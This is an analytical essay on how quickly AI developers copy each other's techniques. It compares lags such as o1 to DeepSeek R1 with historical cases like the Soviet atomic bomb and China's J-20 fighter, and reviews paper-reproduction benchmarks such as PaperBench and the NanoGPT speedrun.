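Some researchers explain this rapid imitation by comparing it to the four-minute mile. *Model capabilities and four minute mile*, by sriramk, recounts that Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954 and that five more runners did so within two years. Sriramk had asked friends at leading AI companies why their models stay so close together. His explanation, which does not require any leaks, was that the companies compete hard, draw on similar ideas and have similar amounts of money and computing power.

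A case from biology better shows how far such knowledge can take a follower. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, astonished specialists in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The academics knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or the training tricks, because DeepMind published its paper on the same day as the team's. By Epoch AI's reading of the charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard accuracy measure and AlphaFold 2 about 90. The team trained its system on 64 chips in four weeks, so chips cannot have been the main obstacle. The missing details may account for some of the ten-point gap.

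A developer that knows every detail of a rival's techniques still needs time to use them. Epoch AI points out that a company that learned everything about a rival's new model on launch day might need three months for its own training run, while the rival keeps improving. The company also has to find out what works on its own systems. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy finished training methods.

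Techniques that apply after the main training run avoid part of this delay. DeepSeek could add reasoning to a base model it already had, whereas anyone copying GPT-3 in 2020 had to train an enormous model from scratch. That is probably one reason why R1 took four months and OPT took 23. Another is that OpenAI's competitors were paying much closer attention by 2024. Two techniques are too few to conclude that insights in general now spread six times as fast.

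### Agents and the newest models

Moonshot's later releases show that a company can have a technique long before it builds it into its best model. Kimi k1.5 could reason in January 2025. *Kimi K2.5* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next flagship, the trillion-parameter K2, appeared in July without that ability, and that a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, followed only in November. The lag behind o1 is four months if measured to k1.5, but 14 months if measured to K2 Thinking. Moonshot may have had commercial reasons for this order, but a developer that wants the combined benefit of a large model and a new training method has to wait for both.

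K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026, also handles images and can direct a "swarm" of agents. According to Willison, Moonshot trained it to make longer sequences of tool calls and to divide a task among several agents working at once. American companies sell similar agents but say little about how they trained them. Without knowing when a developer first used this training, nobody can calculate a lag. Moonshot might even have been first with parts of it.

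The gaps between rival models' launches have become too short for the later developer to have copied the earlier model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week. Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that some observers compared the two. Z.ai must have trained most or all of GLM-5 before it could see Opus 4.6. It may have learned from earlier Claude models, other companies' papers or its own research, but the launch dates don't show which.

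The researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by three to six months. That gap reflects data, chips and methods together, so a developer could keep an important technique secret while its rivals compensated with other improvements.

Release timing also distorts such figures. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models every few weeks or months, and two models seldom have exactly the same score. Suppose a leader scores 60 in January and 70 in July, and a rival reaches 65 in September. The rival is eight months behind the model it has beaten and two months behind the one it hasn't matched. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 65 in April, which makes the gap five months.

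### Telling a leak from a rediscovery

A developer can lose its lead when a technique leaks or when a rival rediscovers it, but it can try to prevent only the leak. If the rival would have made the discovery a month later anyway, perfect secrecy would have extended the lead by only a month. To judge how much a leak mattered, we need to know when the rival would have succeeded without it, which launch dates don't show.

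Cottier estimated that it would have taken someone else six months to find either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. He first extended past trends in the computing power that developers used to train models, to see when those trends would have reached GPT-3's level. The results ranged from two months to more than six years after GPT-3's actual date, depending on which models he included and how he read the trend. He took a weighted average of these results and a researcher's opinion, giving little weight to the longest result, and judged that GPT-3 had come about 11 months early. He settled on six months after considering what his other interviewees told him.

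Cottier concluded that independent discovery had played little part in the spread of models like GPT-3. The first comparable model that anyone announced, from the South Korean company Naver, came a full year after GPT-3. That is more than long enough to build such a model, so Naver probably began after reading about GPT-3. Two facts would make independent discovery more likely, though. OpenAI had published its research on how models improve with scale in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and DeepMind was already working on predecessors of Gopher.

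If he was right about the six months, GPT-3's publication brought Gopher forward from about June 2021 to December 2020. DeepMind would have built a similar model anyway. Nobody has published a similar estimate for o1, and it would be harder to make because several companies were already working on reinforcement learning for reasoning and few described their progress.

### The insights that never appear in the table

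Every case in the table became famous, which helped rivals copy it. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up its imitators. Competitors may take longer to find an unpublicized improvement, such as a better way to filter data or keep a training run stable, or they may never look for it. Outsiders also have no launch date from which to measure how long such an improvement takes to reach rivals.

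How long a technique takes to reach rivals also depends on how it spreads. Cottier left staff leaks and espionage out of his study because they did not seem to have played a part up to then. He knew of no theft of a model like GPT-3, but acknowledged that a fully successful theft would leave no evidence. His cases also come from a time when developers described their methods openly, and all nine papers gave details of the models' design and training.

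Relying on well-known cases can make ideas look harder to keep from rivals than they are. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer argues that rivals now replicate AI breakthroughs in months or even weeks. He cites Meta's LLaMA model, which programmers adapted within weeks after its weights leaked in March 2023. They had a finished model to modify, so their speed shows little about how long it takes to rebuild a technique from scratch. He also cites the transformer and RLHF, but researchers published both, so their spread cannot show how long a company could have kept them secret.

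Discoveries that are still secret would make the average lag look too short even if researchers had perfect dates for all the others. Suppose developers make ten discoveries on the same day. Five reach a rival after four months, and the other five are still private two years later. Averaging only the known cases gives a lag of four months, although half of the discoveries have already stayed private six times as long.

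## How long did rivals take to copy earlier strategic technologies?

Historians can date the events of earlier technology races much more precisely than anyone can yet date those of the AI race, because archives have opened and participants have talked. For example, they know the month a stolen British report on the atomic bomb reached Moscow, and roughly how many people were working on a Soviet bomb three years later.

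The table lists six cases. The dates for warships and aircraft come from Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019). Their paper, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compares Germany's copying of British battleships with China's copying of American fighters. The dates for Soviet bombs come from a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books by the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the bomb in Britain and America.

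| Technology | First success | Rival's first equivalent | Lag | What the rival had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Britain, 1771 | United States, 1790 | 19 years | An emigrant who knew the machines |
| All-big-gun battleship (HMS *Dreadnought*) | Britain, 1906 | Germany, about 1909–11 | 3 to 5 years | Some intelligence, and strong steel and chemical industries |
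| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | A detailed stolen design |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | No useful stolen design |
| Stealth fighter (F-22) | United States, 2005 | China's J-20, 2017, still inferior | At least 12 years | Stolen designs and the wreck of an older stealth aircraft |
| Jet engine for such a fighter | United States, 2005 | None by early 2019 | At least 13 years | Foreign engines to take apart |

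These six cases are a small, non-random sample. Histories of imitation cover technologies important enough to copy, and mostly the copies that succeeded. The last two rows were included because copying was slow, so an average of the six would be meaningless. The lags also depend on what counts as an equivalent. The Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton hydrogen bomb nine months after the American test, but it worked on a different principle. The Soviet bomb of 1955 was the first with features like those of the American design.

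*Decisive Economic Advantage* also lists America's dominance in semiconductors as a lead that eroded. Chipmakers introduce a new generation of chips every few years, so there is no single first success from which to count the years until rivals copied it.

Britain tried to protect its lead in textiles by banning the export of textile machines and the emigration of workers who could build them. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, got hold of local copies anyway, but they did not work properly. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English mill, then emigrated and rebuilt them.

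### What Soviet physicists knew, and what spies told them

The Soviet Union had capable nuclear physicists before it had spies in the American project. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in 1940 after wondering whether he should. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper to convince the British government that a bomb would take kilograms of uranium rather than tons.

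The British MAUD Report, which followed, concluded that a bomb was feasible. A Soviet agent got it to Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Its head, Igor Kurchatov, read the report later that year and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Holloway estimates that only about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, were working on the project in early 1945.

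The most valuable information came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He told the Soviets that plutonium atoms split on their own unusually often, so a bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another would start reacting too early and blow itself apart with little effect. Soviet physicists had no plutonium with which to discover this problem themselves. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it. Theodore Hall, another spy at Los Alamos, sent less detailed material, which the US Department of Energy describes as an important supplement to Fuchs's information that also confirmed it.

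The design thus reached Moscow before anyone knew that it worked, and the Soviet Union still needed four more years.

Soviet secrecy made the intelligence harder to use. Kurchatov could not tell most colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, had seen some of the intelligence, but his team rechecked all of it in case Fuchs was wrong or the Americans had planted it.

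### What the Soviet Union still had to build

In August 1945, the Soviet government had a bomb design but did not know where it would get the uranium. A search party in defeated Germany had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in the town of Neustadt, which Kurchatov said saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits were discovered in eastern Germany in 1946. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet programme. About half of them mined or prospected for uranium, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the plutonium centre, the enrichment plants and similar sites.

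The Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium followed in June 1948, but problems later forced it to shut down. American officials thought the bomb test of August 1949 had come shockingly early, though Kurchatov had originally promised bombs in 1947.

Peierls noted that the Soviet crash programme, which Stalin ordered two weeks after Hiroshima, took about four years, roughly as long as the Manhattan Project. Splitting the lag into two parts shows why this matters:

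lag = how much later the rival started + (rival's building time − leader's building time)

If both sides took four years to build the bomb, the lag is the delay before the Soviet Union started in earnest. Meta's wait before it began its copy of GPT-3 similarly added to its lag. The stolen design could still have helped the Soviet Union, which had a smaller industrial base and was working in a country that the war had devastated.

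### How much time did the spying save?

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project range from almost nothing to several years. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin argued that the Soviets spent so much effort checking the stolen data that they may have saved no time, although the data spared them much uncertainty. The history site Weapons and Warfare estimates one to two years, and Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* two to three. John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, makes the strongest claim. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, he says that the Soviets avoided America's blind alleys and finished at a fraction of the cost, time and manpower. His claim about manpower is hard to reconcile with a workforce of 600,000, and his claim about time with a four-year crash programme.

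The participants had reputations to protect. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Yuri Smirnov rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists had produced the Soviet bomb. Khariton had designed the bomb, so he had an interest in crediting the physicists. Russia's foreign intelligence service had more reason to exaggerate the role of spies, yet one of its leaders, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, also gave the physicists most of the credit. He told reporters that a bomb "is not such a simple device that someone could look at and copy", according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*.

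The estimate of two to three years seems plausible. Without the implosion design, Soviet physicists could have planned a uranium bomb, which can use the simpler method of firing one piece into another, but they would have had to wait until 1951 for Soviet plants to produce any highly enriched uranium. Otherwise, they would have had to discover the trouble with plutonium once they had made some, and then solve it. Fuchs's warning let them work on implosion while others were still building the reactors. But a good team might have solved the problem quickly, so this argument doesn't prove the estimate.

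The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison, because espionage gave the Soviets little help with it. Fuchs had reported on one early American meeting, but the ideas discussed there were misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Zeldovich's group produced a design that a second group showed would not work, and Andrei Sakharov then proposed another. The Soviet Union still matched the American type of bomb three years after the first American test, compared with four years for the fission bomb. By then it had the reactors, the uranium and thousands of experienced people. It had also started work in 1949, well before the American test, so it had less catching up to do.

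### The news that it works

Weapons and Warfare says the real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built at all, and that the Americans gave this away by exploding one. Peierls also counted this knowledge among the Soviet scientists' advantages. After Hiroshima, as after the launch of o1, a follower could spend heavily with much less fear of wasting the money.

Soviet scientists had learned some of this even before the stolen reports. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred from this that the United States had a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one.

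The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded the Soviet government to spend heavily on an atomic bomb, which neither Flerov's letter nor the MAUD Report had done. A technical report could convince Kurchatov, but the people who controlled the money and labour needed to see a bomb work.

German physicists never obtained Britain's MAUD Report, and Werner Heisenberg was vague about how much fissile material a bomb would need. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked him in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought the scientists weren't serious. In August 1945, Heisenberg and other German scientists were being held in an English country house that British intelligence had bugged. He dismissed the six o'clock news of Hiroshima, and the group accepted it only after the nine o'clock bulletin. Historians still disagree about whether he had misunderstood the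 physics or had not really wanted to build a bomb.

The argument for imitation is that a follower saves the cost of research, avoids the leader's mistakes and can spend the savings on improvements. China-US Focus says that China's armed forces can copy American equipment faster and in larger quantities than the United States can invent it, though it adds that being behind offers an opportunity without guaranteeing success. There is good evidence that the strategy works up to a point. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but also says that advanced systems remain difficult to copy.

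### Why stolen designs weren't enough for a stealth fighter

China knew that stealth aircraft worked long before it put one into service. Gilli and Gilli say that Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Its J-20 nevertheless entered service twelve years after the F-22, with features that made it easier to detect and engines too weak for sustained supersonic flight.

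According to Gilli and Gilli, imitation is faster and cheaper than invention only if the imitator already has most of the industry and skill needed to use the knowledge ("absorptive capacity") and the knowledge spreads easily. Both conditions held around 1906. Germany's navy had ignored early intelligence about *Dreadnought*, but it could draw on Krupp's steel and a superior chemical industry to catch up. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two navies' hit rates were close, at 2.3 per cent for German shells and 2.45 per cent for British ones.

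Weapons then became far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, and engineers learn which combinations fail by building and testing them. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge spread across thousands of people, so one defector can bring only a fraction of it. Precise manufacturing is also hard to copy. Three screws that stick out an eighth of an inch from a stealth aircraft's surface can make it visible on radar. The Soviet Union once obtained the method for making America's quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them.

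China has had the most trouble with jet engines. It had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s and spent about $22 billion on its own combat engine between 2010 and 2015. One of the advanced engines intended for the J-20 exploded on the ground in 2015. The Chinese engines in an earlier fighter, which was copied from a Russian one, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours at one point, compared with every 400 hours for those in the Russian fighter.

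Even a technology's original maker can struggle to reproduce it. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

Copying saved China little time on the J-20 fighter. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to service, so most of the J-20's twelve-year lag came from China's later start. Gilli and Gilli estimate that China saved 14 to 20 per cent of the cost per aircraft, but the prices they quote, $143 million for the F-22 and $100–120 million for the J-20, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent.

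Two cases a century apart can't show that complexity alone made the difference. Export controls and intellectual property law also keep technology from China, as the political scientist Robert Farley pointed out in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He added that governments need treaties against proliferation because technical barriers often aren't enough to stop it.

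The evidence is also stronger for the German copy than for the Chinese one. The German ships performed well in battle, whereas outsiders judged the J-20 from its shape, anonymous sources and reports of engine trouble. The National Interest's opinion article *China's J-20 Fighter Is Now a 'Clear Threat' to the F-22 Raptor* claims that China has now caught up. Even if that is right, the lag was well over a decade.

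### Which features carry over to AI

In some ways, AI developers are more like the shipbuilders of 1906 than the makers of stealth fighters. Around 1900, manufacturers of bicycles, sewing machines and cars used the same machine tools, so skills from one trade were useful in the next. Leading AI developers likewise use similar network designs and chips, and much of the same free software. They can adopt a new method that fits these tools without building much new industry, which helps explain how DeepSeek and Moonshot followed o1 within months.

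Some AI insights can also be conveyed in one sentence, like Fuchs's warning about plutonium, which a competent physicist could use as soon as he heard it. An imperfect copy is also more useful in AI than in jet engines. Even a small chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, but a language model slightly worse than the leader's can still attract many customers. Its developer can test a borrowed method on a small model, which takes little compute, before using it on a large one.

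The scarcity of chips suggests longer lags. A developer with good methods and too few chips is in roughly Kurchatov's position in August 1945, with a design and no uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that December that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. His monopoly failed because other governments looked for uranium and found that it was common. A country that can't buy advanced chips, however, has to learn to manufacture them, which requires the kind of accumulated experience that Chinese engine makers lacked. A shortage of chips could therefore last longer than the shortage of uranium did.

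Large training systems might also be hard to copy, because their parts have to work together across thousands of chips. Gilli and Gilli expected software to make imitation harder, since engineers can't use physical laws to work out what a program does, as they can with a wing. But they were writing about software inside weapons. Someone who steals jet engine plans still has to learn to make the parts, whereas stolen training code will run as written on a similar cluster.

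## What can a rival learn from papers, and what do papers leave out?

A rival that has a competitor's paper but not the code must write the code itself and work out whatever the paper leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, because companies now guard their best methods. Others are details that the researchers didn't think worth mentioning or couldn't have put into words.

### What the leading companies still publish

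For about a decade, technology companies hired academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, an article for the news site Semafor, that this arrangement broke down after ChatGPT came out and companies raced to turn research into products. The top companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and sometimes to stop publishing altogether. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

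By then Google, which had published the transformer in 2017, was sharing little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta, the exception, still published its research and let almost anyone use its Llama models. A count of papers would not show most of this change. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford's AI institute, told Albergotti that big companies still published a lot of research, but it was less likely to explain their most advanced models.

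In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish research. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

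Researchers said DeepMind also held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The company replied that its new process shows researchers early on which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The source for this reply is a personal blog, joshuaberkowitz.us, so its exact wording is uncertain. Both accounts could be true, because a company can publish hundreds of papers while withholding the few its competitors most want.

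Six months is a long time by recent standards. If OpenAI had published a full paper about o1 six months after its launch, the paper would have come out nearly two months after DeepSeek and Moonshot released their own reasoning models. Papers delayed that long mostly help slower followers, such as universities and smaller companies. The fastest rivals would still benefit from papers about improvements that aren't visible in a product, because they might not otherwise know what to look for.

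OpenAI now publishes system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safeguards. The preview card for GPT-5.6 shows how the model's performance changes with the amount of reasoning it does, and describes the training material as "diverse datasets". A competitor might use the performance curves to decide how much to invest in longer reasoning, but the description of the data is too vague to build anything from.

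Vetting papers doesn't control everything researchers say in public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list conference presentations and casual conversation among the ways employees unintentionally reveal sensitive information. A company can review a speaker's slides in advance, but not their answers to questions.

### What DeepSeek published about R1

Developers that release a model's weights have less reason to hide its architecture, because anyone who downloads the model can examine it. DeepSeek's paper on R1 is one of the more detailed accounts of how a company trained a leading model. The first version came out with the model in January 2025, and a longer version followed in September after peer review. The table covers the longer version and DeepSeek's earlier report on V3, the model R1 was built on.

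| | What DeepSeek published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the base model, and the weights | Many of the experiments that led to the design |
| Data | How many practice problems of each kind it used, with samples | The complete set of problems, and the mix of sources in the base model's text |
| Training settings | The scoring formula, the number of attempts at each question (16) and the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model | The training code |
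| Failed attempts | Two approaches that didn't work: scoring every step of a solution, and searching through a tree of possible moves | A full record of failed runs and their cost |

A competitor with a good base model could use most of what the R1 paper describes within weeks. For a competitor without one, the main obstacle would be the data the paper leaves out. R1's training rewards correct answers that the model can already sometimes produce, so a company with a weaker base model could follow the recipe exactly and get much less out of it.

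DeepSeek's list of failures can save a competitor money, but it is less reliable than the list of successes because DeepSeek may have abandoned an approach that another team could have made to work.

Companies also get useful methods from outsiders. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in June 2024, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They publish their code and explain what they changed. One result was Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training). Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, according to *Aster* (2026). K2 came out in July 2025, so the method had spread from a model with 124 million parameters to one about 8,000 times as large within 13 months of the competition's start. A company that publishes nothing can use such work as easily as one that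 publishes everything.

### Omitted details and tacit knowledge

Even researchers who want others to copy their work leave a lot out of their papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it. Readers learn which settings worked, but usually not which dozens failed or why the researchers tried them in the order they did.

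Some of what papers leave out would be easy to supply, such as a learning rate, which a developer could send in an e-mail. Tacit knowledge is harder to share, because the people who have it may not realise they are using it. A developer can withhold both kinds, but only tacit knowledge is likely to remain unshared when the developer publishes everything it can.

Machine-learning papers commonly leave out details that would help someone reproduce the work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used 20 papers that a leading 2024 conference had selected for special presentation. Each still needed an addendum, with clarifications from its original authors, before anyone could fairly attempt to reproduce it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined how much computation it would take to reproduce 100 papers from a 2025 conference. It could take the figure directly from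 only 20 of them and had to estimate the rest.

A reader who guesses a missing detail wrongly may not find out for hours. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a disappointing result could come from a misreading of the paper, the data processing, the model, the settings, the hardware or several of these at once. The reader has to run more experiments to find the cause. Much of the work of copying a paper therefore resembles the original research, except that the reader knows what result to expect.

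Patient people can still rebuild many methods from the text alone. In 2019, the researcher Edward Raff reported trying to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent, according to Salunkhe and colleagues. They cite other studies that attribute such failures to missing code, missing data and vague descriptions of experiments. The papers Raff tried all came out before companies began training today's very large models, so his success rate isn't a good guide to how easily a rival could copy those models.

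Many papers now come with code and data. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI classifier to verify the materials released with 687 papers from the 2025 conference. They found that 33 per cent came with code, data and model weights, another 44 per cent with code and data, and 13 per cent with public data but no code. Such releases have made academic research easier to copy, although the leading companies' research has become harder to copy.

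### PaperBench

Several research groups now measure how well AI agents can reproduce papers. PaperBench, which OpenAI researchers introduced in April 2025, is the best known of these tests. An agent receives a paper and its addendum, and must write all the code needed to repeat the experiments. It may search the internet but may not look at the paper's original code. The organisers then run the agent's code on a fresh machine, so that the agent can't type in the published results.

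For each paper, Starace and colleagues spent several weeks working with an author to write a marking scheme. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 yes-or-no items. Some items cover whether the agent wrote a piece of code correctly, and others cover whether the code ran or whether its results match the paper's. The items form a tree, in which each branch gets the weighted average of the marks below it. If a paper has two equally weighted parts and an agent earns 40 per cent on one and nothing on the other, it scores 20 per cent overall. A language model marks the attempts, because a human expert needs tens of hours to mark each one.

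The best agent in the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent, and the other four models scored under 10 per cent. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. The o1 agent led at first but gained little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

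Newer systems score higher, but the testers changed several conditions at once. Chen and colleagues compared AiScientist, a system of several cooperating agents, with GPT-5.5 working in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

| System | Average score | Time limit per paper | Chip | Model that did the marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | 21.0% | 12 hours | Nvidia A10 | o3-mini |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex (2026) | 29.5% | 24 hours | Nvidia H20 | GPT-5.4 |
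| AiScientist with GLM-5 (2026) | 33.7% | 24 hours | Nvidia H20 | GPT-5.4 |

The 2026 systems had twice as much time, a different chip and a different marker, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from better AI. Chen and colleagues' own tests allow a more informative comparison. The GLM-5 model scored 22.6 per cent with a simple set-up and 33.7 per cent inside AiScientist. There, agents save their plans, analyses and experiment logs in shared files, so an agent that joins later can see what the others have tried. When the researchers removed the shared files, the score fell by 6.4 points. Poor record-keeping had apparently lowered the simpler agents' scores by several points, a loss that a reader might otherwise have put down to gaps in the papers.

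Scores also varied widely between papers. AiScientist with GLM-5 scored 61 per cent on a paper about a statistical method and 8 per cent on one about how models forget skills during reinforcement learning. A rival's chances of copying an insight probably vary as widely.

### How much does a description help?

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the NanoGPT speedrun into a test of how much a description of an insight is worth. Each of the 19 tasks starts with the code of one record-holder and asks an agent to match the next record. The researchers varied what the agent received. Some runs got no hint, others got pseudocode (an outline of the program in semi-formal language), an ordinary text description or a short paper about the change, and some got a combination. They measured success as

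share of speed-up recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent's program takes nine, the agent has recovered half of the speed-up.

Agents recovered less than 20 per cent on average when they had no hint. With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered 40 to 43 per cent, and with all three kinds of hint at once its best result was 46 per cent. A short paper on its own helped it much less than pseudocode did, with results between 12 and 25 per cent depending on how the researchers organised the search for solutions. If that holds more widely, a company that vets its papers carefully but lets its engineers describe a program to friends is letting out the more useful information.

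Other models did not show the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the short paper, and DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that R1 tried to make the complicated changes in the hint and produced faulty code. Using a description takes a separate skill, which these models often lacked.

In a further experiment, o3-mini had to work from its own reconstruction of each record instead of the record-holder's code. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60 per cent of the second when it started from the record-holder's code. Small errors in one reconstruction made the next one harder. A rival that tried to rebuild a long series of a leader's private improvements from descriptions could have the same trouble, whereas one that stole the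 leader's latest code would get all the improvements in working order.

These scores come from models released in early 2025. AI systems have since broken records in the competition itself, which requires new ideas as well as copied ones. *Aster* reports that an AI system of that name cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, after two other AI systems had contributed smaller improvements. The gains are tiny, but many people had already spent more than a year speeding up the program. Newer agents would probably do better on the 19 reproduction tasks too, partly because the solutions are public and may be in their training data.

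### Why do attempts to copy a paper fail?

The tests themselves contain good evidence that a low score does not measure tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that researchers have but leave out of their papers. This applies to the 66 per cent of PaperBench that AiScientist failed to earn.

Agents often stop too early. When Starace and colleagues prevented o1 from finishing before its time ran out and gave it instructions suited to longer work, its PaperBench score rose from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent, working from the same papers.

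Limited computing power doesn't explain much of the failure either. Salunkhe and colleagues had four agents attempt each of 100 papers once. For each paper, they set an allowance of chip time that they judged sufficient for its central result. Failed attempts used 29 per cent of their allowance on average. In the 48 attempts with the largest allowances, agents used about 6 per cent of the chip time and succeeded once. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

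The same study grouped papers by what their authors had released. The highest success rate in reproducing papers was 41 per cent for those with code, data and weights, 27 per cent for those with only code and data, and 15 per cent for those without code. The drop suggests that missing code makes copying harder, though differences between the papers in each group may explain some of it. Even with everything released, the best agent failed on 59 per cent of papers. The researchers had checked that the materials were available, so most of those failures must have had some cause other than missing materials, such as software that wouldn't install or an agent that gave up.

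Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and the fourth used Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. None of these were among the strongest models of 2026, so the results may understate what a well-equipped rival could do.

Some of Raff's 93 failures may also be due to flaws in the original work. If a published result came from a bug or a lucky run, nobody can reproduce it, however much they know.

A rival developer also has a different goal from someone taking the PaperBench test. PaperBench gives credit for repeating all of a paper's main experiments, including comparisons with older methods that a company would have no reason to run. The company wants to improve its own model, so if it gets most of the benefit from one trick in the paper, it has copied what it needed, even if its work would earn a low mark. A leading company can also assign ten engineers and a thousand chips for a month, while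 a doctoral student taking the test has 48 hours and one chip.

In other ways the tests make copying look too easy. The researchers who wrote these papers wanted people to understand them, and in PaperBench they also answered questions. Their code is often online, so later models may have memorised it. The experiments are also small. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded anything that needed more than 96 hours on one H100 chip. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and much of the know-how that companies value concerns what goes wrong at that scale. No current reproduction test measures how hard it is to recover that knowledge from a paper.

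### If AI agents become good at filling the gaps

Leaving details out of a paper would protect a developer less if an agent could work them out. Falck and colleagues tested whether developers can train this skill directly. They took 100 well-known papers, removed one results figure at a time, and asked agents to recreate the missing figure within an hour on a seventh of a chip. When the full experiment would have taken too long, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version.

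They used 242 of these tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small model that can hand programming work to GPT-5.5. On tasks from papers in fields it hadn't trained on, such as AI for science, Faraday did better than both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 60 per cent of the time, and its scores were 6 to 8 per cent higher on average. An AI judge gave these scores, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work in a sample of the cases where the judge had preferred it.

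Faraday's lead is modest, and its tasks were far smaller than anything a leading developer would want to copy. But training on some papers helped with papers from other fields, which should not have happened if researchers could only pass on this know-how by working together. Part of the skill of reconstructing an experiment is evidently general, and a company can train a model in it using only published work.

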